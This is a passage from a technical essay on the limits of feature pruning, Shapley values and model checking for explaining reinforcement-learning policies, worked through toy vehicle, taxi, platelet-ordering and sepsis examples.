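Suppose the vehicle from the earlier example has two identical sensors. Both read 1 when there is an obstacle and 0 when the road is clear. The network brakes when

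2o₁ + 2o₂ − 1

is positive. The score is 3 with an obstacle ahead and −1 on a clear road, so the vehicle never collides. Pruning o₁ leaves 2o₂ − 1, which is the rule of the one-sensor vehicle. Every action stays the same and the collision probability is still 0. Pruning only o₂ has the same result. Pruning both leaves a score of −1 in every state, so the vehicle always moves and collides with probability 0.488.

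The vehicle can detect obstacles only with the two sensors. Gross and Spieker assume that a feature has no influence if removing it leaves the measurement unchanged, which would imply that neither sensor influences collisions.

Iterative pruning would remove whichever of the sensors o₁ and o₂ it tries first, and then have to keep the other. A researcher who ran it once would call the surviving sensor essential and the other dispensable, although the two play identical roles in the network.

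Magnitude pruning can make such a result look more reliable than it is. If training had produced weights of 2.1 and 1.9, magnitude pruning would remove the sensor weighted 1.9 every time. But the weights on identical inputs receive identical updates during ordinary training, so the 0.2 difference would come entirely from the random starting weights.

The sensors are perfect duplicates only because the model has no sensor faults, and a backup looks useless in any model that leaves out the faults it protects against. If each sensor independently missed one obstacle in twenty, a vehicle with both sensors would have a collision probability of about 0.19%, compared with 3.7% for a vehicle with one. Single removals would then show that both sensors help.

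### Features that work only together

In the opposite case, each of two features is useless without the other. Suppose the road sometimes crosses a railway. Feature p is 1 when there is a crossing ahead, and q is 1 when a train is coming. Moving is dangerous only when both are 1, which happens with probability 0.2 at each step. The network brakes when the score 2p + 2q − 3 is positive, which requires both features to be 1. Pruning either feature keeps the score at −1 or less, so the network never brakes and the collision probability rises from 0 to 0.488. Pruning both raises it by the same amount.

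Removing one feature at a time correctly shows that this vehicle needs both. But the two effects add up to 0.976, which is twice the effect of removing everything. For the duplicate sensors, the two effects add up to 0.

Single removals can also make irrelevant features look essential. Give the one-sensor vehicle two thermometers, t₁ and t₂, that always show the same temperature of at least 1 °C, and suppose that its braking score is

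2o − 1 + 5t₁ − 5t₂.

The thermometer terms cancel, so the vehicle behaves as before and finishes the road with probability 1. The table shows that probability after pruning.

| Features removed | Vehicle's behaviour | Finishes |
|---|---|---|
| none | brakes for obstacles | 1 |
| o | always moves | 0.512 |
| t₁ | always moves | 0.512 |
| t₂ | always brakes | 0 |
| t₁ and t₂ | brakes for obstacles | 1 |

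Single removals make t₂ look more important than the obstacle sensor, but the vehicle drives just as well with both thermometers removed. Training is unlikely to produce weights this large that cancel this neatly, but smaller versions are quite possible because only the sum of the two weights affects the vehicle's behaviour.

### Necessary, sufficient or important on average

Calling a feature "important" blurs three questions:

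- Is it necessary, given all the other features? Removing it alone answers this.
- Is it sufficient together with a given set of features? To find out, a researcher keeps that set and the feature, and prunes everything else.
- How much does it contribute on average, over all the sets it could join?

Each of the duplicate sensors is sufficient by itself but not necessary. The crossing and train features are both necessary, but neither is sufficient without the other.

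Let m(K) be the probability of an accident when a researcher keeps the features in set K and prunes the rest. K is sufficient if m(K) ≤ m + ε, where m is the probability measured before pruning and ε is the tolerance. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient. The vehicle with duplicate sensors has two minimal sufficient sets, {o₁} and {o₂}. If a network had ten such pairs and needed one sensor from each, it would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sufficient sets.

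A similar concept in research on classifiers is the abductive explanation, a minimal set of features whose values guarantee a given prediction whatever values the other features take. When there is an obstacle, o₁ = 1 guarantees braking because the score is at least 1 even if o₂ = 0. The same holds for o₂, so the decision to brake has two abductive explanations, each consisting of one sensor.

On a clear road, o₁ = 0 does not guarantee that the vehicle moves, because it would brake if o₂ were 1. The only abductive explanation for moving therefore contains both sensors. Pruning gives a different answer because it tries only the value 0 for the missing sensor. If we count only readings that can occur together, one sensor is again enough.

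Some of this carries over to sequential decisions. Suppose a set K of features guarantees the policy's action in every state it reaches. Then the policy takes the same actions even if arbitrary values replace all its other features, so the induced Markov chain and the answer to every PCTL query stay the same. This condition is often stricter than a query requires, as the query about finishing within three actions showed. A global explanation must also use the same K in every state, while abductive explanations for individual states can use different features.

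Finding a minimal set of features is harder for pruned policies than for abductive explanations. If some features guarantee a prediction, adding more features can't undo the guarantee. A researcher can therefore find an abductive explanation in one pass, by trying to free each feature in turn and keeping those that are needed. With a pruned policy, adding a feature to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. For the vehicle with thermometers, {o} is sufficient for finishing the road, but {o, t₁} is not. A loop that removes one feature at a time would reject every removal and stop with all three features, although {o} alone is enough.

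### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for cooperative games, measures each player's average contribution. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates it with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. A vote needs a simple majority, so any two parties can pass it together but no party can pass it alone. Each party's Shapley value is therefore one third, despite the difference in seats.

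For d features in a set F, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |K|! (d − |K| − 1)! / d! · [m(K) − m(K ∪ {i})],

where the sum runs over all sets K that do not contain i. The bracket is the reduction in risk when feature i joins K. The weights make the result equal to an average over all orders in which someone could add or remove the features. With two duplicate sensors there are two orders. Removing o₁ has no effect if it goes first and an effect of 0.488 if it goes last, so its Shapley value is (0 + 0.488) / 2 = 0.244. The value for o₂ is the same, and together they account for the full 0.488.

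Beechey and colleagues list four conditions for a fair division. The contributions must add up to the total effect. Two features must get equal credit if adding either one to any set makes the same difference, and a feature that never makes a difference must get none. In a weighted combination of two games, the contributions must combine with the same weights. The Shapley value is the only division that meets all four conditions.

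It removes the dependence on order, but the average hides the difference between redundancy and teamwork.

| | Duplicate sensors | Crossing and train |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one feature | 0 | 0.488 |
| Effect of removing both | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| Each is necessary | no | yes |
| Each is sufficient alone | yes | no |
| Shapley value of each | 0.244 | 0.244 |

The bottom row doesn't help an engineer decide whether the vehicle can run with a broken sensor. Averaging doesn't fix the problems with zeroing either. For the probability of finishing, the Shapley values computed by pruning are 0.325 for the obstacle sensor, 0.337 for t₂ and −0.175 for t₁. The thermometer t₂ has the highest value, even though it is irrelevant to driving, because many of the averaged sets contain only one of the two thermometers.

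### Shapley values for agents

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) use Shapley values to divide an agent's expected total reward among its features. They hide features either in one state or in every state. When features are hidden, the agent follows the average of the original policy's choices over all states that match the remaining features, weighted by how often the agent visits those states.

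In one small grid, the agent's horizontal position contributed 1.43 to the total reward and its vertical position contributed 0.64. In one square, knowing the vertical position had a negative value because an agent that knew only this coordinate was more likely to turn the wrong way. Knowing it did no harm when the agent also knew its horizontal position.

The Minesweeper example shows what happens to redundant features in a larger problem. The board has 16 squares and two hidden mines, which gives about 175,000 states. In the analysed positions, many squares revealed where one of the mines was, but only one square revealed the other. That square received by far the most credit. The remaining squares still matter together, because hiding all the clues to the first mine would leave the agent unable to locate it.

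Researchers can also find convincing explanations for incorrect values. In a taxi task, the 2023 paper reported that the horizontal coordinate contributed less than the vertical one. It explained that an agent that knew only its column might try to pick up a passenger in the wrong place. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues reported that they had accidentally swapped the two values. They said the earlier discussion was not entirely incorrect but considered only some of the combinations that go into the average.

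How a method fills in missing features also affects how it divides credit between duplicate features. If the network gives o₂ a weight of 0 and uses only o₁, pruning gives Shapley values of 0.488 for o₁ and 0 for o₂. The averaging method of Beechey and colleagues gives 0.244 to each sensor, because o₁ can be inferred from o₂. In their example, a vehicle follows the arrows on road signs that also show the distance to its destination. The distance gets half the credit because it alone would be enough to infer the turn at both junctions.

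Beechey and colleagues prefer this method because it avoids impossible observations. They also argue that trained networks tend to use every available feature to some degree, so a weight of exactly 0 is rare. But the values 0.488 and 0 better show which sensor this particular network relied on.

### The cost of testing combinations

The number of possible removals grows quickly.

| Removals | 8 features | 47 features |
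|---|---|---|
| one at a time | 8 | 47 |
| every pair | 28 | 1,081 |
| every subset | 256 | about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |

If building and checking a chain took five seconds, testing every subset of the eight platelet features would take 21 minutes for one query. Testing every pair of the 47 sepsis features would take an hour and a half, and testing every subset of them would take about 22 million years.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this enumeration by training neural networks to estimate the values for all states at once. They tested the estimates on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, small enough to compute the exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01. That still allows a root-mean-square error of up to 0.1, which would be too large for many safety probabilities, such as the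 platelet policy's stockout probability of 0.029.

Beechey and Şimşek also applied the method to versions with up to 36 features and at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states. Training took roughly as many updates as with 24 features, but nobody can check the accuracy because computing the exact values is infeasible. In one example, an early guess that later guesses had made redundant received a neutral value, which they consider sensible. The duplicate sensors are a reason for some caution about that interpretation. A redundant feature usually gets a share of the credit, because it helps whenever its substitutes are missing, so a value near 0 might also be an estimation error.

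### What the published rankings leave open

For each query, Gross tested the full set of eight platelet features and the eight subsets with one feature removed, which leaves 247 of the 256 subsets untested. Removing x₅ raised the stockout probability by about 0.304, and removing x₄ raised it by about 0.256. If these effects added up, removing both features would give a stockout probability of about 0.59. A result close to 0.33 would instead suggest that the two removals cause much the same failure. It would also be useful to remove the weekday together with x₄ and x₅, since the network might be able to infer the day from these stock counts.

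The gap matters more for Gross's claim that the sepsis policy relies almost entirely on earlier dosing, because the features that describe the patient's condition overlap heavily. The SOFA score summarizes how badly several organs are failing, and doctors calculate it from measurements such as blood pressure and blood chemistry. A network that loses the score or one of these measurements could still use the others. Even if each feature has only a small effect alone, their joint effect could be large.

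Gross notes that the policy might fail elsewhere because past doses are correlated with clinical condition. This correlation is also a reason to distrust single removals. One more run could test his conclusion by pruning every feature that describes the patient's condition and keeping the dosing history. If the survival probability stayed near 0.8751, the result would strongly support his conclusion. A fall towards 0.78, the result of random treatment, would be harder to interpret, because setting so many features to zero at once could by itself disrupt the network's output.

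### Several explanations inside one network

Neurons can be redundant too, and some may start to matter only after another is removed. Suppose neuron A outputs the obstacle reading o, a later neuron B computes max(0, o − A), and the vehicle brakes when 2A + 2B − 1 is positive. In the intact network, B is always 0 and A alone triggers braking. If A is removed, B becomes equal to o and the vehicle still brakes for every obstacle. Removing B alone changes nothing either. Removing neurons one at a time would therefore not reveal A's role in braking, and recording only their normal activity would not reveal that B can replace A.

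*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes many behaviours as the result of structured interactions among several components. Researchers therefore look for circuits, which are subnetworks whose components together produce a behaviour.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether such an explanation is unique. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then tried every circuit in the network by removing all the other neurons and connections, much as in pruning, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They also found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates,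 such as AND and OR.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training the same network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

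These counts include more than minimal sufficient sets, because a valid circuit and the same circuit with a few harmless connections added are counted separately. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, so choosing the smallest circuit does not remove the ambiguity.

Every circuit that computes XOR must use both inputs, so all 85 circuits depend on the same features and differ only in their connections. The XOR result is therefore less discouraging for feature pruning than it first appears. A researcher could be right that a taxi policy needs its fuel gauge even if many different sets of connections could carry the reading.

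Safety probabilities allow more alternatives than the XOR test does, because a pruned policy can choose different actions from the original and still have the same collision probability.

Méloux and colleagues point out that having several valid explanations need not be a problem for someone who only wants to predict or control a network. Likewise, an engineer who wants a smaller taxi policy can use any subnetwork that stays safe. The ambiguity is a problem for someone who wants to know which connections the original policy used. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are tiny and that large language models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear in larger networks should show why.

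### Random orders, groups and lists

The simplest remedy for order dependence is to repeat the loop in many random orders and record how often each feature remains. Each of the duplicate sensors would remain about half the time, and the crossing and train features would remain every time. This procedure could still miss a rare minimal set. If only one order in a hundred leads to that set, the probability of missing it is 0.37 with 100 random orders and 0.05 with 300. For the sepsis policy, 300 orders would take about 14,100 chains, or nearly 20 hours at five seconds per chain.

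Trying random orders would not help with the two thermometers, because every order begins with a removal that fails. Removing correlated features as a group would solve that case. Grouping also reduces computation. Gross lists the sepsis features under ten headings, such as vital signs, blood gases and fluid balance, and testing all 1,024 subsets of these groups would take about an hour and a half. Beechey and colleagues (2023) suggest a similar approach for Shapley values when an agent has thousands of features.

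Features that carry the same information have to be in the same group, though. Severity scores repeat information from the vital signs and blood tests, so removing one heading at a time could still miss what the policy relies on. Pairwise correlations might not reveal every overlap either, since several stock counts together may identify the weekday when no single count does. A large effect from removing a group also doesn't show which of its features the policy used.

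With any search method, a researcher can report every minimal sufficient set found instead of a single list of essential features. For the duplicate sensors, the report would be "o₁ or o₂", which is short and correct. For a network with eight features, the report could contain up to 70 sets, the maximum when no set contains another. A reader could then look for features that appear in every set, but if the search was incomplete, such a feature might still be unnecessary, because the search may have missed a set without it.

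## From a changed probability to a claim about global behaviour

Even a complete list of minimal sufficient sets would be based on a single probability for each pruned network, and very different changes in behaviour can produce the same probability.

### Splitting an effect by state

If every episode ends, the effect of pruning is a sum with one term per state. Let r(s) be the probability that the *original* policy, starting from state s, has an accident before the episode ends. Then r is 1 in an accident state, 0 in a safe final state, and equal to the original measurement m at the start.

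As the pruned policy runs through an episode, the value of r changes from state to state, and these changes sum to the last value minus the first. The last value is 1 if the episode ends in an accident and 0 otherwise, so its average over many episodes is m̂. The changes therefore sum to m̂ − m on average.

If the pruned policy takes action â in state s, the average change in r over the next step is

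e(s) = Σ Tr(s, â, s′) · r(s′) − r(s),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. This is the extra risk of taking â once and following the original policy afterwards. It is 0 wherever the two policies agree. Grouping the steps by state gives

m̂ − m = Σ N̂(s) · e(s),

where N̂(s) is the expected number of times the pruned policy visits s. Researchers in reinforcement learning know the same identity for rewards as the performance difference lemma.

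In the four-state patient example, pruning changes one action, in a state that every patient visits once, so the whole effect is the extra risk of that action, 0.68 − 0.14 = 0.54. For the vehicle with one sensor, the effect is a sum over three positions. The original vehicle never collides, so moving into an obstacle has an extra risk of 1. The pruned vehicle meets an obstacle at position 0 with probability 0.2, at position 1 with probability 0.16 and at position 2 with probability 0.128. The total is 0.488, as before.

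Removing x₅ from the platelet policy raised the stockout probability by about 0.304. One bad order could account for all of it, if the pruned policy placed that order in 30.4% of runs and a stockout always followed. So could an extra risk of about 0.004 on each of the roughly 70 ordering days. A manager could guard against the single bad order with a special rule, but not against orders that are slightly wrong every day. (With a time limit, the state has to include the number of steps left, because the same stock is riskier with 150 steps to go than with 10.)

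Some of the terms may belong to states that the original policy never visits. For example, the pruned policy might first reach an unusual mix of old and fresh stock without harm, and only then place a fatal order. Analysing the original chain would not reveal that order. To calculate the term, a researcher would have to start the original policy in the new state and compute its risk from there.

The split is also not unique, since an equally valid version uses the original policy's visits and evaluates later risk under the pruned policy. For the vehicle, the two versions rank the three positions' contributions in opposite order.

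| Position of the obstacle | Pruned policy's visits, original policy's later risk | Original policy's visits, pruned policy's later risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.128 |
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.128 | 0.200 |
| Total | 0.488 | 0.488 |

The pruned vehicle often crashes before it reaches position 2, so it makes fewer mistakes there. The original vehicle always gets that far, and braking is most valuable at the end because less can go wrong afterwards. Anyone who claims that "most of the danger comes from the start of the road" therefore needs to say whether they mean the original or the pruned vehicle.

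The formula fails if the pruned policy can run forever. When pruning the relabelled sensor makes the vehicle brake in every state, its probability of finishing falls from 1 to 0. But braking once and then returning to the original policy leaves that probability at 1, so every term in the formula is 0. A time limit solves this because each wasted step then uses up some of the time.

None of the pruning studies breaks an effect down by state. Doing so should be easy for a chain of about five thousand states, since numerical model checking computes r for every state at once.

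### The same probability from different behaviour

The terms can be negative, so pruning that makes a policy safer in some states and more dangerous in others may have a total effect of 0. This cannot happen with the sepsis policy, which reaches every state and is optimal from each, so no changed treatment can make up for the harm done by another. If removing a feature left survival exactly at the optimum, the pruned policy would have to choose an optimal treatment for every group of patients it encounters.

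For other policies, one more query would provide a stricter test. COOL-MC could label every state in which the original and pruned policies take different actions, and Storm could compute the probability of ever reaching such a state. The two policies behave identically until then, so pruning can change the probability of any event by at most this amount. If it is 0, pruning changes none of these probabilities. For the vehicle it is 0.488, even though pruning does not change the probability of finishing within three actions.

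Gross's study of taxi networks written by language models contains some extreme examples of networks that behave differently but have the same model-checking result. A language model wrote every weight from the PRISM code, the requirement and the shape of the network, and the networks were not trained. Storm then computed the optimal actions in each state where the outcome was still open, and Gross counted how often each network chose one of them.

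Two of the six networks for the basic two-job task chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states, but completed both jobs with probability 1. Each network chose badly in up to about 5,200 of the model's 8,560 states. A policy that succeeds with probability 1 can't take a harmful action in any state it reaches, so the bad choices must be in states these taxis never reach, except where COOL-MC replaced an unavailable action with a workable one. Pruning could change thousands of these choices without affecting the measurement.

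The longer task is identical to the shorter one until the job counter, one of the networks' ten inputs, reaches 2. Gross therefore concludes that the two networks that failed at a third job went wrong in states where the counter had reached 2. Gross and Spieker's trained taxi still completed two jobs without passenger_loc_x, but for the same reason, we can't tell whether it could complete a third.

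Gross also checked the six networks against the four-unit fuel requirement, which their instructions had not mentioned. Four met it with probability 1 and two with probability 0, a difference that the two-job query had not shown.

The edited network that broke the fuel requirement chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states, so it was wrong in at most about 110 of the model's 6,880. If all episodes begin with the same job, as they do in another version of this taxi environment, one bad decision on that job would make every run break the requirement. In the decomposition, this would be one visit with an extra risk of 1. The language model repaired the network in one round, after seeing the computed probability, a sample of the network's decisions and a simulated episode.

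### Ceilings and floors

A measurement can also stay the same because it is already at the limit of what any policy can achieve, which is why a removal cannot raise the sepsis policy's survival probability. Gross also computed the lowest and highest values that any policy can achieve for other sepsis queries. In these queries, "severe organ failure" means a SOFA score in the top quarter of states, and lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients.

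| Probability of | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| survival | 0.633 | 0.8751 | 0.242 |
| survival without ever having severe organ failure | 0.2986 | 0.4667 | 0.168 |
| severe organ failure together with high lactate | 0.2047 | 0.4145 | 0.210 |

A change of 0.1 would be 41% of the range for survival, but 60% of the range for survival without severe organ failure. Reporting effects as a share of the range would make them easier to compare across queries. The policy is optimal for overall survival but not necessarily for the other two outcomes, so a removal that lowers survival might improve one of them. Gross reports the effects of pruning only for survival.

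Long time horizons also create ceilings. Suppose the vehicle's collision risk on every move is 0.2 after removing one feature and 0.1 after removing another. On a road of three steps, the collision probabilities are 0.488 and 0.271. On a road of thirty steps, they are 0.999 and 0.958, so the two features look almost equally important. With no time limit, the platelet policy would almost certainly run out of stock eventually, with or without pruning, so nearly every feature would have an effect of 0.

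Replacing the probability with an expected time can avoid this. On an endless road, the two pruned vehicles would drive for 5 and 10 moves on average before colliding. Storm can compute expected times, and Gross uses them in the platelet study, although not to measure the effects of pruning.

### Asking when a feature or action matters

*PCTL Model Checking for Temporal RL Policy Safety Explanations* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) combines model checking with explanations of when a policy relies on particular features. Gross applied this approach to the platelet and sepsis policies. While COOL-MC builds the chain of the unpruned policy, it labels each state with the feature that ranks first there in the permutation test, and it can also label the state with the chosen action. Queries can then use these labels as they use "empty" or "collision".

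Action labels show that the number of states in which a policy prescribes a treatment can be a misleading guide to how many patients receive it. The sepsis policy prescribes the maximum dose of fluids without blood-pressure drugs in 20.4% of states, but 54.1% of patients receive that treatment at some point. It prescribes the maximum dose of both in 2.8% of states, which 10.3% of patients reach. An until query gives a probability of 0.216 that a patient survives without any treatment, and these patients make up about a quarter of all survivors. An average effect of pruning would not show any of these results.

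For platelets, Gross computed the expected number of steps until each order size first occurs. Most sizes occur fairly soon, but an order of 19 units takes about 4 × 10⁸ steps on average, or more than half a million years. The policy never chooses seven of the sizes according to the results section, or six according to the discussion. Gross identifies these sizes by their infinite expected times, but the expected time is also infinite if the policy orders a size in some runs and never in others. Querying the probability that each size is ever ordered would be safer.

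He also computed when each feature first becomes the top-ranked one. x₁, the oldest stock, ranks top in the starting state. The weekday takes 3.0 steps on average, x₅ takes 10.7 and x₃ takes 20.9, or about ten days. These times measure only the first occurrence, so x₁could rank top at the start and hardly ever again. The expected number of visits to states where a feature ranks top would better support a claim about the policy as a whole.

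Neither study links the feature labels to accidents. One way to do so would be to compute the probability that the blood bank runs out without first passing through a state where x₅ ranks first. If that were close to 0.029, almost every stockout would happen without such a state, which would be hard to reconcile with x₅ being central to them. If it were close to 0, x₅ would rank first at some point before almost every stockout. It still might not cause them, because x₅ could rank first at some point in nearly every run, including runs without a stockout.

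### Replacing one action everywhere

A researcher can also leave the network unchanged and override one of its actions. Gross, for example, replaced 14-unit platelet orders with 6-unit ones. The replacement affected 11.8% of the reachable states, but the probability of a stockout fell only from 0.029 to 0.0287, and that of a full store from 0.0105 to 0.0103.

Gross infers that the policy orders 14 units when the blood bank already has enough stock to absorb a smaller order. The model allows an order of 14 only if the store holds at most 16 units, and demand averages between 5 and 8 units on weekdays. Alternatively, the network may compensate by ordering more the next morning, when it observes the lower stock, unless the weekend has begun. The 11.8% is also a share of states rather than visits, so the policy may place these orders less often than the figure suggests.

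Since stockouts fell slightly, there must be a situation in which ordering 6 units is safer than ordering 14, because the total in the decomposition can be negative only if at least one term is negative. This is surprising, since a smaller order leaves less stock for the next day. It might happen if the larger order causes the network to order too little afterwards.

This method avoids the main difficulty with feature pruning, because the network still receives true observations and the change to its behaviour is known in advance. But it provides no direct information about features. Listing the orders that change when x₅ is pruned would connect the two methods. The list might show that the pruned policy orders nothing on many Wednesdays.

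An earlier version changed actions only immediately before a failure. In *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, Gross and Spieker (2024) studied a cleaning robot that ran out of energy with probability 0.603. They extracted the states where the robot's action led directly to a failure, and asked GPT-4 Turbo what had gone wrong and what to do instead. When they verified the policy with the suggested actions, the probability fell to 0.406. Using the network's second choice in those states instead raised the probability from 0.603 to 0.660.

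Better decisions at the last moment can remove at least a third of the risk. The remaining probability of 0.406 could come from earlier mistakes, situations that no policy can avoid, or poor suggestions. Gross and Spieker judged about three quarters of the 44 explanations they reviewed to be correct. The suggestions also depended on how they described the environment, and a description written specifically for the energy problem lowered the probability to 0.265.

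Action replacement is interventional in the terms of *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, although Gross calls it "counterfactual". An interventional question is about how likely an outcome is after a change, such as a new policy. A counterfactual question is about how a run that has already happened would have ended with such a change, under the same random events. Pruning is also interventional, so it can show that stockouts become more common without x₅, but not whether a particular stockout would have happened anyway.

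### Comparing neurons across groups of states

Co-activation graphs describe the activity inside the original network and how it differs between groups of states. In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) use model checking to collect the reachable states that belong to a query. They then run the network on each group of states and compute the correlation between the activations of every pair of neurons, including the input neurons. The neurons become the nodes of a graph, with the correlations as link weights.

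Two standard algorithms then analyse the graph. PageRank gives a neuron a high score if it correlates strongly with other high-scoring neurons, and the scores of the input neurons are used to rank the features. The Louvain algorithm divides the neurons into communities with strong links inside them and weaker links between them.

In principle, the method could compare states that lead to an accident with states that don't, but the published experiments compare other sets of states. For the taxi, Gross and Spieker compare the 12 states for completing one job with the 206 states for completing two. They also divide the 206 states into 22 critical ones, where the network's best and worst action scores differ by at least 100, and 184 others.

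| States | Highest-ranked features |
|---|---|
| one job | fuel, x-coordinate of the destination, jobs done |
| two jobs | passenger's destination, jobs done |
| critical | passenger's destination, passenger on board |
| not critical | passenger's destination, taxi's x-coordinate |

The communities overlap by about 97% between one job and two, and by about 93% between critical and non-critical states. Gross and Spieker conclude that largely the same parts of the network handle both groups. For the cleaning robot, the features ranked in the same order for running out of energy and for switching rooms at the wrong time.

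The high rank of the passenger's destination and the job counter in the one-job ranking is hard to understand. The first passenger always has the same destination, and the job counter stays at 0 until the delivery. A neuron with constant activation has no defined correlation with anything, so the rank of these two features must depend on the few states in which they change, if the data include any, or on how the software handles constants.

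To check the rankings, Gross and Spieker pruned the top features. Without the destination and the job counter, the taxi completed two jobs with probability 0.25. The pruned taxi probably takes every passenger to the same place, and one passenger in four wants to go there. Gross and Spieker suggest instead that it selects one of the four destinations at random, but the policy is deterministic, so the randomness must come from the environment.

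Pruning fuel, the destination's x-coordinate and the job counter reduced the probability of completing one job to 0. With the job counter and both destination coordinates pruned, the taxi must still have finished its first job at least a quarter of the time. The complete failure therefore seems to depend on losing the fuel reading, or on keeping only the destination's y-coordinate. Pruning each feature separately would show which.

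Gross and Spieker take both results to confirm that their method finds the relevant features. But they don't report pruning low-ranked features for comparison, and removing any two or three of the taxi's inputs might do similar damage. A correlation also doesn't show that one neuron influences another. Two neurons can rise and fall together because both respond to the taxi's position, even if only one affects the action.

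### Which global claims need more than pruning

Pruning alone can support a claim about the whole chain if the claim stays close to the measurement. Two examples are "with x₅ fixed at 0, the blood bank runs out within 100 days in a third of runs" and "this policy does not need the pending order to keep its stockout risk at 2.9%".

Claims about how widely a policy uses a feature need state labels, preferably weighted by visits. A claim that the policy behaves the same without a feature needs the probability that the original and pruned policies ever disagree, because one unchanged measurement is not enough evidence. An explanation such as "without x₅ the policy orders too little before the weekend" needs action labels for both policies, and the decomposition to show that those orders contribute most of the extra risk. Replacing only the suspect orders with the original policy's would then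 test the explanation. If the stockout probability stayed near one in three, the explanation would be wrong.

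## Whether the pruned network still explains the original

Iterative pruning can produce a network small enough to study, and researchers hope its rules are the ones the original policy followed. Suppose ten rounds removed 89% of the platelet network's weights while the stockout probability stayed near 0.029. The pruned network would be about as safe as the original, but it might follow different rules, especially if the researcher retrained it between rounds.

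### A retrained vehicle that uses the other sensor

Suppose the original network in the vehicle with two identical obstacle sensors uses only the first sensor and brakes when 2o₁ − 1 is positive. A pruning loop removes o₁, and the collision probability rises from 0 to 0.488. The researcher retrains the network instead of undoing the cut, and the network learns to brake when 2o₂ − 1 is positive. The collision probability returns to 0, so the loop accepts the cut. Someone examining the final network would conclude that the vehicle avoids collisions by using its second sensor, which the original network did not use.

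No PCTL query on this model can reveal the mistake. The two sensors always show the same reading, so both networks take the same action in every state they reach.

Without retraining, the loop would have had to restore o₁, because the original's other weights do not respond to obstacles. The lottery ticket procedure keeps even less of what the original learned than ordinary retraining does, because it resets the surviving weights and preserves only the choice of which weights to keep.

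A researcher could test whether the pruned and retrained network still explains the original by training a second, unpruned network as a control, starting from different random weights, and comparing both with the original. If the pruned network resembles the original no more closely than the control does, the pruned network's rules probably describe the task rather than the original policy.

### Comparing actions

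The most direct comparison is how often the two policies choose the same action. Let π be the original policy, π̂ the pruned one, and R the set of states that the original reaches. Their agreement is

A = |{s ∈ R : π̂(s) = π(s)}| / |R|.

The agreement figure needs a baseline because the sepsis policy prescribes no treatment in 32.4% of states, so a pruned network that never treated anyone would still have an agreement of 32.4%. The formula also counts every disagreement equally. If the original network orders 14 units of platelets, a pruned network that orders 13 is marked down as much as one that orders none.

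Weighting each state by N(s), the expected number of times the original policy visits it, gives

A_w = Σ N(s) · [π̂(s) = π(s)] / Σ N(s),

where the bracket is 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise. This is the agreement that someone would find by following the original policy at work and asking at each step what the pruned one would do.

Weighting agreement by how often each state is visited can hide failures in rare emergencies. Suppose the vehicle with one sensor drives 100 steps and meets an obstacle with probability 0.01 at each step. After pruning, it always moves. This matches the original 99% of the time, but the probability of a collision is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. The unweighted agreement is only 50%, because half of the reachable states have an obstacle ahead. But an unweighted count can also miss a fatal error, as Gross found with the edited taxi network that broke its fuel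 requirement.

Neither formula covers states outside R. The platelet policy reaches about 0.3% of its model's 1.68 million states, so even perfect agreement would leave the rest untested. This matters for anyone using the explanation to predict what happens when demand changes or a sensor fails. For the retrained vehicle, the untested states are those where the two sensors disagree, and the original and retrained networks always choose different actions in those states.

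| Comparison with the original | Retrained, two sensors | Pruned, one sensor, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Change in collision probability | 0 | 0.63 |
| Agreement over reachable states | 100% | 50% |
| Agreement weighted by visits | 100% | 99% |
| Agreement over all sensor readings | 50% | 50% |

Friedman and colleagues showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) that a simplified version of a language model can closely match the original on familiar inputs but diverge from it on unfamiliar ones.

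It is less clear which states to test beyond those the original policy reaches. Many states in the platelet model are so unlike anything in training that both networks' actions may be arbitrary. The more relevant states are those that the pruned policy reaches and those that the original would reach after an operator overrode one of its orders. In the sepsis model, the original already reaches all 717 states, so there are no others to test, but a researcher could use individual patients' measurements instead of group averages.

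If the pruned network agreed with the original on every input, including observations that could never occur, we could use it to tell which features the original uses, because that depends only on how the original's actions respond to its inputs. We still couldn't tell which neurons or connections the original uses, since two networks can compute the same function in different ways.

### Predicting a new intervention

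A stricter test is whether the pruned network predicts how the original responds to an intervention that was not used in the pruning. The researcher applies the intervention to both networks and verifies both again. If the pruned network explains the original, the effects should be similar.

For the retrained vehicle, a suitable intervention is a fault that fixes o₂ at 0. This fault raises the retrained network's collision probability by 0.488, while the original network's stays at 0. Here the test amounts to pruning o₂ in the original network, so it requires only one more chain.

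For platelets, Gross replaced 14-unit orders with 6-unit ones, and the stockout probability barely changed. Repeating this on the pruned network could serve as a test, but the network could pass just because it rarely orders 14 units. An intervention that had a large effect on the original network would be more informative, especially if competing explanations predict different results.

This kind of test covers only the interventions that researchers try. A pruned network can also pass by accident if both networks are already at the limit of what the query can measure. Researchers should therefore try several interventions and report both failures and successes.

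### Image classifiers after pruning

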